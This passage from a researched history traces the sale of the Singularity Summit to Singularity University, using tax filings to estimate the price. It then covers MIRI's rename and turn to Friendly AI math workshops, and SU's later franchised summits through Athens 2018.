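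Neither organisation published the contract or the price in its announcement. The Institute was to help produce the Summit in "some succeeding years", but the organisations didn't specify how many years, which ones, or what the Institute would do as co-producer. It might choose half of the speakers or simply lend its name. This mattered to anyone who valued the Summit as a place to discuss the dangers of AI, because the Institute's continued involvement was the only promise in the announcements that bore on the Summit's content. The organisations also didn't say whether the Institute could start another conference, or whether SU would receive the lists of past attendees and sponsors.

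Neither side named the people who negotiated the deal. There is no public evidence that Kurzweil or Thiel arranged it, and the release quotes neither man, although both had relevant connections. Kurzweil had a role in both the Summit and SU. Thiel was a donor to the Institute and, by 2014, had also given money to SU through his private foundation.

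## What the tax filings show about the price

Neither side published the price, but the Institute had to report its income each year on its Form 990. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns, gives the main figures from 2010 onwards. The Institute reported no income from selling assets in 2010 or 2011, then $332,324 in 2012 (20.3 per cent of its revenue) and $365,806 in 2013 (21.2 per cent). The database does not identify the assets or the buyer.

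These figures suggest that SU paid at least $332,324, and a later return suggests a total of about $1 million, paid in instalments. Both amounts are inferences, since none of these figures is identified as a payment from SU.

| Year | Donations | Programme revenue | Asset sales | Total revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $0 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $270,229 |
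| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 | $946,356 | $955,744 | −$9,388 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $319,847 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,020,290 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $6,794 | −$129,329 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $180,058 |

Total revenue also includes interest and other small items. The asset-sale column shows gains, or what the Institute received minus what it had paid for the assets, so the 2014 figure is negative because of a loss. The Institute had built up the Summit rather than bought it, so its gain on that sale should be close to the price.

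### Which of the asset sales were to SU

The 2012 money almost certainly came from SU. The deal closed that December, and the Institute is very unlikely to have owned shares or property that it could have sold for a gain of more than $300,000. It started the year with total assets of $439,304 and had earned $11 in investment income during 2011.

The 2013 money is harder to explain, but it could be a second payment from SU, which would bring the total to $698,130. The amount is similar to the 2012 figure, and the timing fits the terms of the deal. SU had acquired the Summit when it announced the purchase, but not yet the Institute's name or web domain, so it may have held back part of the price until the Institute handed those over.

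But by then the Institute also had XRP, a cryptocurrency, to sell. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), the software developer Jed McCaleb gave it XRP worth $525,000 at the time of the gift. XRP's price then rose sharply, and by 27 March 2014 the Institute had raised about $227,000 by selling roughly a quarter of its holding.

The XRP sales are too small to explain all of the 2013 figure. A quarter of the gift was worth about $131,000 when McCaleb made it, so the gain was probably around $96,000, which would leave about $270,000 unexplained. Even if the Institute made all these sales in 2013 and counted the full $227,000 as gain, about $139,000 would remain. Other donated assets, such as bitcoin, could account for some of the remainder, but a payment from SU is the most likely source.

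The full returns for the two years should narrow this down, because Form 990 separates sales of securities from sales of other assets. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* web page has a section for its returns and lists an accountant's review report for each year.

### Evidence for a price of about $1 million

The best clue to the full price is a change in the Institute's accounting. Until 2014 it used cash accounting, which counts income when the money arrives. It then switched to accrual accounting, which counts income when an organisation earns it, even if the buyer has yet to pay. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) mentions the switch. If SU was paying in instalments, cash accounting would have spread the price over several years, while accrual accounting would put all of it in 2012.

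The Institute's 2014 return appears to restate its 2012 income. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a detailed copy of the return on the Siviq website, includes a five-year schedule that tests whether a charity has broad public support. Filers that change their accounting method are supposed to restate the earlier years on this schedule. The Institute listed gross investment income of $1,000,268 for 2012, but it had originally reported only $332,805 for that year from interest and asset sales combined.

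"Investment income" normally means interest, dividends and rent, but the Institute also used this line for gains and losses on asset sales. Its 2014 entry is a loss of $117,755, which equals that year's $11,574 of investment income minus the $129,329 it lost on selling securities. If it treated 2012 the same way, subtracting that year's $481 of interest from the entry leaves $999,787 from asset sales. That is $213 short of $1 million, a round number that looks like an agreed price.

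The Institute's change of accounting methods provides a rough check on the price. When it switched, the Institute had to account for $663,840 of net income that it had earned before 2014 but not yet reported. Donations explain about half of this, since the restated donations for 2012 and 2013 are $339,810 higher than the original ones, which leaves $324,030 from other sources. If SU had agreed to pay $1 million, and both years' asset sales were payments towards it, SU would still have owed about $302,000 at the start of 2014. That is close to the remaining amount, though the adjustment would also have included unpaid bills and other small items.

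Instalments would have made sense for SU too, since paying $1 million at once could have taken most of its cash and savings.

The schedule's figure of $1,000,268 may be wrong. The schedule has at least one mistake, since it gives no investment income for 2013, when the Institute had reported $22,876. Combining two years' income in one column wouldn't explain the figure, because the amounts originally reported for 2012 and 2013 total only $721,487. Civic Intelligence's copy of the 2015 return also shows $1,000,268 and omits the 2013 figure, but this adds little support, since the same accounting firm prepared both returns and could have copied the numbers.

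The tax returns for 2014 and 2015 also don't show whether SU owed the Institute money, because neither names a debtor. At the end of 2014 the Institute was owed $307,971, not counting promised donations. Its only programme revenue that year was $6,794 from ebooks, so the amount owed may have included SU's last instalment. It was exactly $200,000 more than the Institute's legal fees for the year, which were $107,971, and this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Perhaps someone had agreed to repay the legal fees, in which case SU could have owed no more than the other $200,000. The total owed to the Institute fell to $122,740 by the end of 2015.

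A price of $1 million fits more of the evidence than $332,324 or $698,130. It explains the restated figure for 2012, much of the 2013 asset sales and the size of the accounting adjustment. In January 2013, MIRI described the money as "a sizable chunk of funding", which is consistent with any of the three prices.

### The price compared with the Summit's income

Even the lowest of these prices was high relative to the Summit's income. The closest measure of that income is programme revenue, the fees a nonprofit charges for its charitable activities. This was $295,086 in 2012 and fell to $1,203 in 2013, when MIRI no longer had its own conference. MIRI said the Summit's revenue came mainly from tickets.

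Programme revenue is only a rough measure of the Summit's income, though. CFAR was still part of the Institute for much of 2012, and MIRI's appeal for that winter's fundraiser mentions five CFAR workshops that year, including one for entrepreneurs, so the 2012 figure may include workshop fees. It may also leave out some of the Summit's income, because the Institute could have recorded sponsorship as donations, along with sales of some tickets it had promoted as tax-deductible.

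Few people seem to have paid full price. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) advertised two-day tickets to that year's Summit at $635, with an increase due in the middle of the month. At $635 each, only 465 tickets would have brought in all of the year's programme revenue. The organisers expected more than 800 people, and the Singularity Institute's 2011 plan put the Summit's usual attendance at about 1,000. Many people must have come free or at a discount, unless the Institute recorded a good deal of ticket money elsewhere.

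This also helps explain how the Summit's costs fitted into the Institute's budget. Programme revenue in 2010 was only $158,891, and a conference that took in about that much could have been slightly profitable, as staff told GiveWell, without using up most of the budget.

A price of $332,324 would equal just over one year of programme revenue at the 2012 level, $698,130 about 2.4 years and $1 million about 3.4 years. If the Summit kept a tenth of that annual revenue as profit, or about $30,000, SU would have needed 11 years to earn back even $332,324. SU is therefore unlikely to have bought the Summit for its existing profits, and probably valued its name and audience more.

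Without the sale, the Institute's 2012 surplus of $319,847 would have been a deficit of $12,477. This lends some support to the view that the Institute needed the money. But it needed the money to expand rather than to survive, since the deficit would have been less than 1 per cent of its spending, and it had run a similar deficit in 2011.

Losing the ticket income did little harm to the Institute's finances in 2013. Expenses fell by $612,006, nearly half, as the Institute stopped paying for the Summit and CFAR's finances became fully separate. MIRI also noted that some supporters had donated less, or not at all, because they had bought Summit tickets, so donations may have replaced part of the lost ticket income. Donations rose by about a third that year, although McCaleb's gift could account for all of the increase.

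### The Friendly AI fund

The Institute had promised most of the sale money to its separate Friendly AI fund but did not say exactly how much. More than half would be over $166,000 if the price was $332,324, or over $500,000 if it was $1 million.

The team did not exist yet. In its winter fundraising appeal, MIRI said it planned to set up what the team would need and "try hard to recruit enough top-level math talent to launch it". It made sense to save the money until there were people to hire, particularly if SU was paying over several years.

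The Institute could afford to keep its promise, because it could have covered its ordinary costs in 2012 and 2013 while leaving almost all of SU's money unspent. Excluding asset sales, its income fell short of its expenses by only the $12,477 above in 2012 and exceeded them by $654,484 in 2013.

Whether it did so is unclear, because its later reports do not account for the fund. MIRI's fundraising review for 2013 covers only donations and grants. It mentions that the Institute had sold the Summit and now employed three full-time Friendly AI researchers, and it sets a target of $1.7 million for the following year to expand that work. It does not mention a fund from the sale, although donors might have wanted to know how much was left.

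The tax returns for 2014 and 2015 do not mention the fund by name either. Civic Intelligence's figures show $681,566 of "temporarily restricted" money at the end of 2014 and $426,798 a year later, with no stated purpose. This money probably wasn't the fund, because under US accounting rules, money normally counts as restricted only if a donor attached conditions to it, not if the nonprofit chose to earmark it.

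The Institute's savings are a better candidate. According to Civic Intelligence, it held $335,341 in savings and short-term deposits at the start of 2014, within about $3,000 of the total from its 2012 asset sales. The balance grew by only $721 in 2014, as it might if the Institute had set aside SU's first payment and left it there. By the end of 2015 it had fallen to $20,408.

The Institute may have spent the savings on researchers that year, when its staff costs rose from $496,830 to $730,162. But it also added about $407,000 to its publicly traded securities in 2015, so it may have invested the money instead. The savings could equally have been an ordinary reserve that happened to be about the size of SU's payment.

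## The Institute after the sale, from 2013

SU owned the Summit from December 2012, but the Institute took about eight months to hand over the rest of what it had sold. The Institute announced its new name in January 2013, launched a new website in February and gave up its old web address that summer.

### A new name and a new address

The Institute chose the name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" after market research. It expected supporters to complain that the name was vague, but said the vagueness was an advantage. Researchers had told it that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that an organisation's activities might change. University centres, such as the Stanford AI Laboratory, tend to have general names for the same reasons.

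This advice counted against some of the names discussed the previous summer. *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* had proposed four: the Center for AI Safety, the I. J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. Several readers preferred the Center for AI Safety because it described what the Institute did, and one thought Beneficial Architectures Research sounded like research on earthquakes.

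JoshuaFox pointed out that the new name could belong to any AI research group, including one trying to build intelligent machines as fast as possible. But he liked it because it avoided "artificial intelligence" as well as "singularity". He had worked at a software company that never used the phrase "artificial intelligence", even internally, because it had been in disrepute since the field's slump in the early 1990s.

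The move to a new website took longer. The dates below come from the Institute's announcements and from Timelines, which relies on archived copies of web pages.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 January 2013 | The Institute announces its new name but stays at singularity.org |
| 11–28 February | The new site, intelligence.org, begins to work |
| 28 February | The Institute announces the new site |
| By 7 March | Email addresses at the old domains have stopped working |
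| 2 March to 4 July, at least | singularity.org redirects visitors to intelligence.org |
| By 4 August | SU is running singularity.org |

SU therefore took over the address sometime between early July and early August. If it held back part of the price until then, as the Institute's tax return for 2013 may suggest, the payment would have fallen due then.

The Institute lost little by giving up singularity.org, which it had controlled since 2011 but had made its main site only in June 2012. JoshuaFox remarked that the "cool new domain name" had arrived shortly before it stopped being relevant. The Institute couldn't get miri.org, but its new site, intelligence.org, averaged 28,613 visitors a month in 2013, about twice as many as the old site.

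Oddly, the Institute moved to singularity.org at about the time it began discussing a sale. In a review of its outreach in 2013, MIRI says it decided to negotiate with SU in the middle of 2012. The Institute may not have expected the talks to succeed, or they may not yet have covered the name. MIRI adds that it would have kept running the Summit if SU had not bought it.

The same date makes it more plausible that Karnofsky's May 2012 critique influenced the sale, since the Institute seems to have decided to negotiate around the time it appeared or soon after. But the review does not mention him.

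### The people who left

Two people who had built up the Summit left the Institute around the time of the sale. One was Amy Willey, who had organised the last three Summits. According to Timelines, she had joined as an intern in 2009 and uncovered that year's theft from the Institute, which was partly why it hired her. She left because of the sale and her move to Michigan, where her husband's company was based.

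The other was Michael Anissimov, who became the Institute's advocacy director in 2004 and later ran its media work. He left in January 2013 but continued to volunteer. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) attributed his departure to the sale and to "major changes" in its communications strategy, and thanked him for helping to build up the Summit until SU wanted to buy it. In April, MIRI announced that its executive assistant, Ioven Fables, was also leaving, because it no longer needed a full-time assistant after turning to technical research.

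Michael Vassar had already stepped down as president. In a tribute to him, the Institute called the sale "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit". The comparison is loose, since founders who sell a start-up usually keep the proceeds, while this money went to the Institute. The Institute also suggested that the Summit might not have been Vassar's greatest achievement, and gave more weight to the local groups of supporters he had started in New York and helped to start in the Bay Area. Early members of the New York group included Willey and Carl Shulman, who became one of the Institute's researchers.

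Even after the departures, the Institute had only one researcher, Yudkowsky, among its five full-time staff at the end of 2013. MIRI defended this ratio by arguing that good administrators are easier to find than people who can do Friendly AI research, so its researchers should spend almost no time on administration. It expected to hire two more researchers in the first half of 2014.

### Workshops in place of a conference

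In April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into outreach that year and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It made these plans after dozens of hours of discussion and advice from more than 20 outsiders.

The Institute said it was doing less outreach because it doubted that further publicity would achieve much and thought that two university centres could do the job better. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was already doing more to publicise the problem of making AI safe, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was starting to. Both had a prestige that the Institute could not match. But in February, Muehlhauser had written in a comment on JoshuaFox's post that the Cambridge centre still had no funding.

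For its research, the Institute chose mathematics over philosophy and forecasting, partly because it was easier to interest academics in precisely stated problems, which a mathematician could work on without sharing the Institute's views about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of the Institute's first mathematical result within hours of its appearing online.

That result came from the four-person workshop of November 2012 and concerned self-reference. If an AI will build only a successor that it can prove to be safe, and the successor reasons in the same way, the AI would need to know that whatever the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. The Institute called this problem the "Löbian obstacle".

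The workshop's participants found a partial way round a related theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which shows that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. They gave sentences probabilities instead of treating each one as either true or false. The Institute hoped the same approach would help with the Löbian obstacle, but had not yet shown that it would.

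It held five more workshops in 2013, four in Berkeley and one in Oxford.

| Month | Participants | Length | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 12 | Three weeks | As many open problems as possible |
| July | 8 | One week | Logic and self-reference |
| September | 11 | One week | Decision theory |
| November | 11 | One week | Logic and self-reference |
| December | 13 | One week | Logic and self-reference |

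The workshops were tiny compared with the Summit. Only 35 researchers took part during the year, not counting a few who came for a first day, and the Institute expected most workshops to cost about $5,000 each. It also moved to a larger office near the Berkeley campus, partly to make the workshops easier to host, according to MIRI's review of its operations.

Muehlhauser thought the Institute had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its previous years combined. He called this a subjective impression and pointed out that the Institute had not previously prioritized publishing such research. He also thought that Yudkowsky's unpublished work before 2013 amounted to far more than the workshops had produced.

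Most workshop participants were under 30, and only three held a university post at the level of assistant professor or above. Participants did less independent work on Friendly AI afterwards than Muehlhauser had hoped, and senior researchers often told him that the Institute's work was too informal or unclear for them to follow easily.

The workshops replaced the Summit as a way to find staff. Nate Soares, then at Google, taught himself much of the necessary mathematics from the Institute's list of recommended courses and attended the December workshop. He joined the Institute a few months later and succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015. A conference for 800 people might also have attracted him, but the Institute would have learned much less there about his mathematical ability.

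### What remained of outreach

The Institute still did some public events. Its staff gave talks at Stanford, Oxford, three technology companies and the Effective Altruism Summit, a conference for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Muehlhauser estimated the audience sizes from memory, and his figures add up to 195 people, about a quarter of a typical Summit audience.

The Institute also held two parties for its supporters in the Bay Area. The first, on 11 April, celebrated its "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute. A visiting researcher explained the Löbian obstacle, and there were poster boards where the mathematicians could explain their work and other guests could doodle. About 50 people attended according to the newsletter, or about 65 according to the later review. The second party, in September, marked the publication of James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*,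 a book about the dangers of AI. The Institute invited several prominent journalists to each party, but neither produced a major story.

Muehlhauser concluded that most of this direct outreach had achieved little, except for the talks at the Effective Altruism Summit, which led to donations. Indirect outreach seemed to work better. When he asked people who had started to help the Institute how they had found it, the most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky was publishing online in instalments. In 2013 the Institute gave away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters.

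His explanation was that an audience interested in future technology is less useful than one that wants to reason better. He was writing about the response to Yudkowsky's early work, but the same argument would apply to the Summit, which attracted people interested in future technology.

There is at least one strong counterexample. The physicist Max Tegmark, who spoke at the 2011 Summit, co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to work on threats to human survival. Timelines quotes a 2015 comment in which Carl Shulman said the Summit played a key role in getting Tegmark interested, and so in the organisation's founding. Shulman had worked for the Institute, so he was well informed but not neutral. If he was right, one of the Summit's most important effects appeared only after the Institute sold it, and Muehlhauser could not have counted it in his review of 2013.

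### The promise to co-produce the Summit

The Institute had agreed to remain a co-producer of the Summit "in some succeeding years", but there is no sign that it ever co-produced one with SU. In April 2013, when no Summit had taken place since the sale, it told supporters that it still co-produced the Summit and that this took "limited effort".

In early 2014 the Institute confirmed that there had been no Summit in 2013 and that SU had not yet scheduled another. It still expected to co-produce the event for "the next couple years", with "minimal effort", but the scheduling was up to SU. Timelines lists the Institute's workshops and conferences for several more years, but no Summit after 2012. It also states that SU did not continue the tradition of the original Summit, though SU later held its own events.

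The promise was therefore weaker than it may have seemed in December 2012. The Institute could not make SU hold a Summit, and it might not have had much influence over the programme anyway, because it planned to do so little as co-producer.

The two organisations stayed on good terms. In 2013 Singularity Hub, the news site that SU had bought just before the Summit, published a review of Barrat's book by Louie Helm, the Institute's deputy director. The Institute traced at least 60 sales of the book to that review.

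In August 2026, MIRI's web page about the Summit still described it in the present tense. A copy of the page from March 2025 calls it "an annual conference" that the Institute and SU produce together. The list of talks stops at 2012. The Institute probably updated the description after the sale and then forgot about it, so the page is evidence of what the Institute expected in 2013, not that any later Summit took place.

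### How supporters reacted

Most supporters who commented on LessWrong approved of the new name. Some thought "singularity" sounded pseudoscientific or had lost its meaning, and one said the old full name had always seemed clunky. But one commenter disliked the change, though they attributed this to nostalgia, and another found the new name awkward to say aloud. A third doubted that the change was worth whatever SU had paid for it.

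Several readers looked up the new acronym. One found a Malaysian town called Miri. Another found a *Star Trek* episode of the same name, in which a disaster has killed most of a planet's people and the surviving children will not believe it threatens them too. The second reader thought the episode was a perfect symbol of the Institute's situation. Someone replying for the Institute said nobody there had known the plot.

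The main criticism in the comments on JoshuaFox's post about the sale was of the Institute's prospects. One commenter wrote that if the Institute was right about AI, the situation was "quite hopeless". Another, Mitchell Porter, asked whether the Institute would now hold "Machine Intelligence Summits" on the separate problems in Friendly AI. Its workshops that year came close to this, though they were for invited researchers, not the public.

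These commenters were self-selected and already followed the Institute closely, so donations are a better test of whether supporters objected to the sale. The winter fundraiser began on the day SU announced the purchase and met its target, although the Institute had to extend the deadline by 15 days, to 20 January. The sale may have put off some donors, but a slow fundraiser could have many other causes.

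### EA Global as a successor

Timelines suggests that some of the Summit's character survived in EA Global, a series of conferences for the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of them consider AI one of the most serious risks to humanity. Timelines bases this on 2017 Facebook posts by Alyssa Vance and others, including Kaj Sotala, a former researcher at the Institute. It does not specify which characteristics EA Global inherited.

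Timelines also mentions that Amy Willey, now Amy Labenz, has organised EA Global in some years. Her Effective Altruism Forum profile, *Amy Labenz*, describes her as head of events at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Having run three Summits, she would have brought useful experience of booking speakers and managing large events. But this doesn't show that she modelled EA Global on the Summit, and a shared organiser could explain similar logistics even if the events had different purposes.

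The better argument for the comparison is that effective altruism events took over some of the Summit's role in introducing the Institute to donors and potential researchers. In 2013, the Institute's talks to about 50 people at the Effective Altruism Summit brought in donations, but it had no evidence that its talks elsewhere had attracted anyone new. Paul Crowley, commenting on JoshuaFox's post that February, had already called the "efficient charity world" the Institute's closest relative outside the groups working on threats to human survival.

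Otherwise the two conferences are quite different. The Summit was about technology and brought together people with little else in common, including hedge-fund managers, sceptical journalists and a magician. EA Global is about doing good, so it also covers causes such as global poverty and animal welfare that have little to do with the singularity. EA Global belongs to an organised movement, whereas many people at the Summit had no particular loyalty to the Institute.

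EA Global is also part of a much larger programme than the Summit, which the Institute held once a year, always in the United States. *Upcoming conferences*, a schedule on the effective altruism movement's website, lists EA Global events in the Bay Area and London for 2026, and smaller conferences in cities such as Bogotá, Singapore and Istanbul in late 2025.

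## Singularity University's summits, 2013 to 2019

SU held its first summit after the sale in Budapest on 15 and 16 November 2013. In August it had advertised the event as Summit Europe, a conference to teach executives about "exponential technologies", its name for fields such as AI, robotics and biotechnology that it expected to improve at an accelerating rate. In the announcement, Singularity University (2013) also promised regional summits with local partners in major cities around the world. By the end of 2019, these summits had taken place on at least four continents.

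### Budapest and the old name

SU did not present Budapest as the eighth Singularity Summit. Diamandis called it "our first open-summit", and the announcement never mentions the conference that SU had bought eight months earlier. The Institute didn't count Budapest as a Summit either, and told supporters in early 2014 that there had been none in 2013.

Brad Templeton, who taught at SU, did connect the event to the Summit. His 2013 blog post *Robocars European Tour* described it as "a combination of the popular Singularity Summit series and the Singularity University Program". SU also reused some of its own language. When SU bought the Summit, Nail expected it to add to SU's "innovation pipeline" and global network, and Diamandis used nearly the same words about SU's programmes in the Budapest announcement. SU seems to have applied its plans for the Summit to a new event with a narrower audience.

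That audience was senior managers. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity University Summit Europe 2013* (2013) invited "C-level" leaders (chief executives and their immediate colleagues) to five sessions on AI and robotics, biotechnology, security, medicine, and economic disruption. The AI session was to cover robotic surgery, driverless cars and personal assistants, and their effects on various industries. The security session came closest to the Institute's concern about AI that nobody could control, but its subject was criminals using AI and other technologies.

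Kurzweil was on the programme, as he had been at every original Summit. The press article *Science fiction is swiftly becoming fact* (2013) reports that he predicted people would begin to 3D-print clothes by 2020, some from cheap downloaded designs.

The Liszt Academy (2013), which hosted the summit, called it SU's first event outside the United States. This is doubtful because, according to its own announcement, SU already offered executive programmes around the world. The summit was more likely SU's first big conference abroad.

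### From Budapest to a worldwide series

Summit Europe moved to Amsterdam in November 2014. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity University Summit Europe 2014* (2014) advertised an audience of more than 900 executives, entrepreneurs and policy makers, and pitches from start-ups. One of the six sessions was on AI and robotics. Another, on how society should organise itself for accelerating change, covered topics including unemployment, inequality, privacy and discrimination.

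Later summits were mostly national. The table lists some of them, along with the Global Summit that SU held in San Francisco.

| Date | Summit | Local organiser or backers | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Europe (Budapest) | – | – |
| November 2014 | Europe (Amsterdam) | – | Over 900 expected |
| November 2016 | New Zealand (Christchurch) | Kaila Colbin | Over 1,400 |
| August 2017 | Global Summit (San Francisco) | – | About 2,000 expected |
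| August 2017 | South Africa (Midrand) | Mann Made Media; Standard Bank | – |
| October 2017 | Canada (Toronto) | SU alumni; banks and other companies; Ontario's government | Over 1,000 expected |
| February 2018 | Australia (Sydney) | Kaila Colbin | Roughly 1,100 |
| November 2018 | Greece (Athens) | Niki Siropoulou | 1,327 |
| February 2019 | Spain (Madrid) | – | – |
| November 2019 | Greece (Athens) | – | – |

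Most of these figures come from organisers, and several are forecasts. The Sydney figure is an estimate based on Sporty's *Kaila Colbin*, a short biography that credits Colbin with introducing more than 2,500 people to SU's ideas at the New Zealand and Australian summits. If each country had only one summit, Sydney drew about 1,100 people. Even so, SU's summits were probably larger than the originals, which usually attracted 800 to 1,000 people, and SU's took place several times a year.

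The Christchurch summit opened on schedule despite a major earthquake hours earlier. Engineers inspected the arena that morning, and according to the NZ Herald, aftershocks continued while visitors tried virtual reality and software controlled by thought. Roger Dennis, a consultant who had helped choose the programme, wrote in NBR's *Fast forward* (2016) that the audience included company directors, politicians, teachers and school pupils. Dennis wrote at most length about a talk by Mark Sagar, a University of Auckland researcher, who showed a lifelike computer-generated baby that smiled when he spoke to it and looked anxious when he moved out of its sight.

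The official name was now usually "SingularityU [Country] Summit", but people still used the old name as shorthand. Dennis wrote about "the Singularity Summit in Christchurch", and the brochure for Athens included the line "Singularity Summit is coming for the first time in Greece." SU might have been able to call its events summits without buying anything, but because it owned the trademark, nobody could object when its partners and the press dropped the "U".

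Definitions of the singularity varied. Dennis described it as the point where AI surpasses human intelligence and called the concept controversial. Bloomberg later defined it as the idea that people will one day merge with machines. The mayor of Christchurch, quoted in Scoop's *Sell out Summit to lead the future for New Zealand* (2016), looked forward to embracing "the realm of possibility that sits at the cusp of singularity".

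### The Global Summit and the "Exponential" conferences

In 2012 SU had promised a single "expanded Summit". The Global Summit of 13 to 15 August 2017 came closest, since it was a large conference in San Francisco, where the Institute had held its last Summit. It was also partly a showcase for start-ups. According to a notice on AlphaGamma, a website for young entrepreneurs, SU would choose up to three applicants for each track of its Global Grand Challenge Awards and give them space to exhibit to 2,000 leaders from business and government.

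SU also ran conferences called Exponential Medicine, Exponential Finance and Exponential Manufacturing. Each was for people in one industry, whereas the summits covered many technologies for a mixed audience. The Exponential conferences did not use the name SU had bought, so they are not successors to the original Summit. Some people spoke at both the Exponential conferences and SU's summits. Daniel Kraft, who led Exponential Medicine, also spoke at the summits in Budapest and Amsterdam.

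### How a local summit worked

The Institute had organised its own conference, but SU left much of the work to partners. According to a later page on its website, SU allows an "approved partner" to deliver summits and short leadership courses in a country or city. The partner found the venue, sponsors and audience. SU supplied the name and many of the speakers, and some of its staff travelled to the events.

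The arrangement resembles TEDx, in which volunteers organise local versions of the TED talks. The resemblance is probably deliberate. According to the We Are Family Foundation's *Lara Stein*, Stein created TEDx and later ran SU's global expansion. Colbin, SU's ambassador in New Zealand, also held the TEDx licence for Christchurch. TEDx licences were free, though, and SU was by now a company with investors. Wikipedia's *Singularity Group* describes the "Country Partner" arrangements that SU added in Brazil and Australia in 2019 as franchises, which would normally involve a fee. SU did not say in its announcements what partners paid or how they shared the profits.

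In South Africa, for example, Standard Bank, one of the country's largest banks, hosted the summit, and Mann Made Media, an events company, organised it. Mining Weekly's *Singularity University to host inaugural summit in Africa* (2017) lists the accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte, the telephone company MTN, the software company SAP and a radio group as further partners. The summit became annual, and by 2020 its organiser, Mic Mann, was co-chief executive of SingularityU South Africa, according to Bizcommunity (2020).

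Former SU students initiated the Canadian summit. They recruited "founding members" that included four large banks, Google, Deloitte, the oil company Suncor and the Government of Ontario, according to Singularity University's *Bringing the best to Canada and sharing our best with the world*. The plan was to hold the summit in a different Canadian city each year. The organisers' advance notice, *From CRISPR to cryptocurrencies, robotic rights to personal privacy* (2017), lists its themes as citizenship, healthcare, prosperity and energy.

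Most tickets cost more than the Institute's, which had been $498 in 2009 and $635 in the summer of 2012. South African tickets were 12,500 rand for early buyers and 15,000 rand for everyone else, roughly $1,000 to $1,200 at the time (TechSmart, 2017). According to a forum post, RobotShop's *SingularityU Canada Summit* (2017), the Toronto event sold out even though its "super early bird" price was 1,750 Canadian dollars, about US$1,400.

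Organisers lowered these prices for some people. *SingularityU Australia Summit*, an email on the website of the health technology group HiNZ, offered readers with a discount code $1,000 off the full price in Sydney and mentioned special rates for start-ups, teachers, charities and young people. The full price must therefore have been well over $1,000, and many people will have paid much less.

The model depended on partners with local knowledge, which they could take elsewhere. In July 2018, five months after the Sydney summit, Colbin and Stein launched Boma, a network offering summits, corporate training and executive education. Boma hoped to have partners in 50 countries within five years, according to Boma New Zealand's *New Zealand partner launches new global learning network*. Colbin told The Press' *Global learning initiative Boma launches in New Zealand* (2018) that Boma designed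 its events "towards outcomes rather than ideas". She did not mention SU, and the newspaper still listed her as curator of SU's New Zealand programme. But Boma offered much the same thing as SU, and one of its co-founders had run SU's expansion. SU's new Australian partner in 2019 may have replaced Colbin.

### A summit in detail: Athens, November 2018

The first Greek summit, held in the Athens Concert Hall on 19 and 20 November 2018, is the best documented of the series because the organisers published both a timed programme and a report. The report (SingularityU Greece Summit, 2019) counts 1,327 attendees from more than 440 companies and 30 universities. About 1,700 more people watched a live stream at schools, universities and partners' offices. Attendees gave the summit 4.8 out of 5 when asked whether they would recommend it, but the report does not give the number of respondents.

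Siropoulou, the summit's director, thought Greece needed to catch up with other countries in technology. According to Neos Kosmos, a newspaper for Greek Australians, entry cost €500 (about $570), with scholarships and free "impact tickets" for some people. Research centres and universities could show the live stream for free. The ticket was cheaper than the Institute's had been in 2012, perhaps because Greece was still recovering from a long economic crisis.

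Ticket income could still have been considerable. Tickets would have brought in about €660,000 if everyone in the hall had paid full price, and about €330,000 (some $380,000) if only half had. Even the lower figure is more than the Institute's entire programme revenue for 2012. These estimates exclude sponsorship income and the costs of the hall, the speakers' travel and any fee SU charged.

Deloitte, the main sponsor, announced in *SingularityU Greece Summit* (2018) that it would be "Platinum Global Partner" as part of a worldwide partnership with SU. Two of the nineteen speakers, John Hagel and Larry Keeley, worked for Deloitte, and the firm also ran a workshop on the future of tax. Deloitte sold advice on the changes its speakers were describing, though their presence doesn't prove that it bought their speaking slots, since Hagel had also spoken in Amsterdam.

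Ten of the others were from SU: Diamandis, eight members of its teaching faculty and its director of design. The rest included the head of a Greek cement company, a director of Vodafone, a roboticist and a jazz saxophonist. Kurzweil was not among the speakers, although the brochure quotes him and names him as a founder of SU.

Diamandis opened with Kurzweil's point about exponential growth, using the example that thirty steps, each doubling the distance, would take a person about 26 times round the Earth. He then described what SU calls the six Ds. A product becomes digital, and its growth is deceptively slow until it disrupts an industry. It then dematerialises, as cameras and torches did when they became part of a phone. Finally, most of its price disappears and it becomes available to nearly everyone. The lesson for managers was to act during the deceptive stage, before a competitor did.

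Other speakers applied this to Greece. Keeley proposed innovation zones with tax incentives, and Amin Toufani, SU's chair of finance and economics, called for reforms to tax, labour and bureaucracy. Diamandis told the journalist Alexis Papachelas that Greece had everything San Francisco had, "except maybe mindset", and that it should have a billion-dollar investment fund. Speakers at the original Summit had never offered a plan for a national economy and were more likely to talk about humanity as a whole.

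### How the programme compared with 2012

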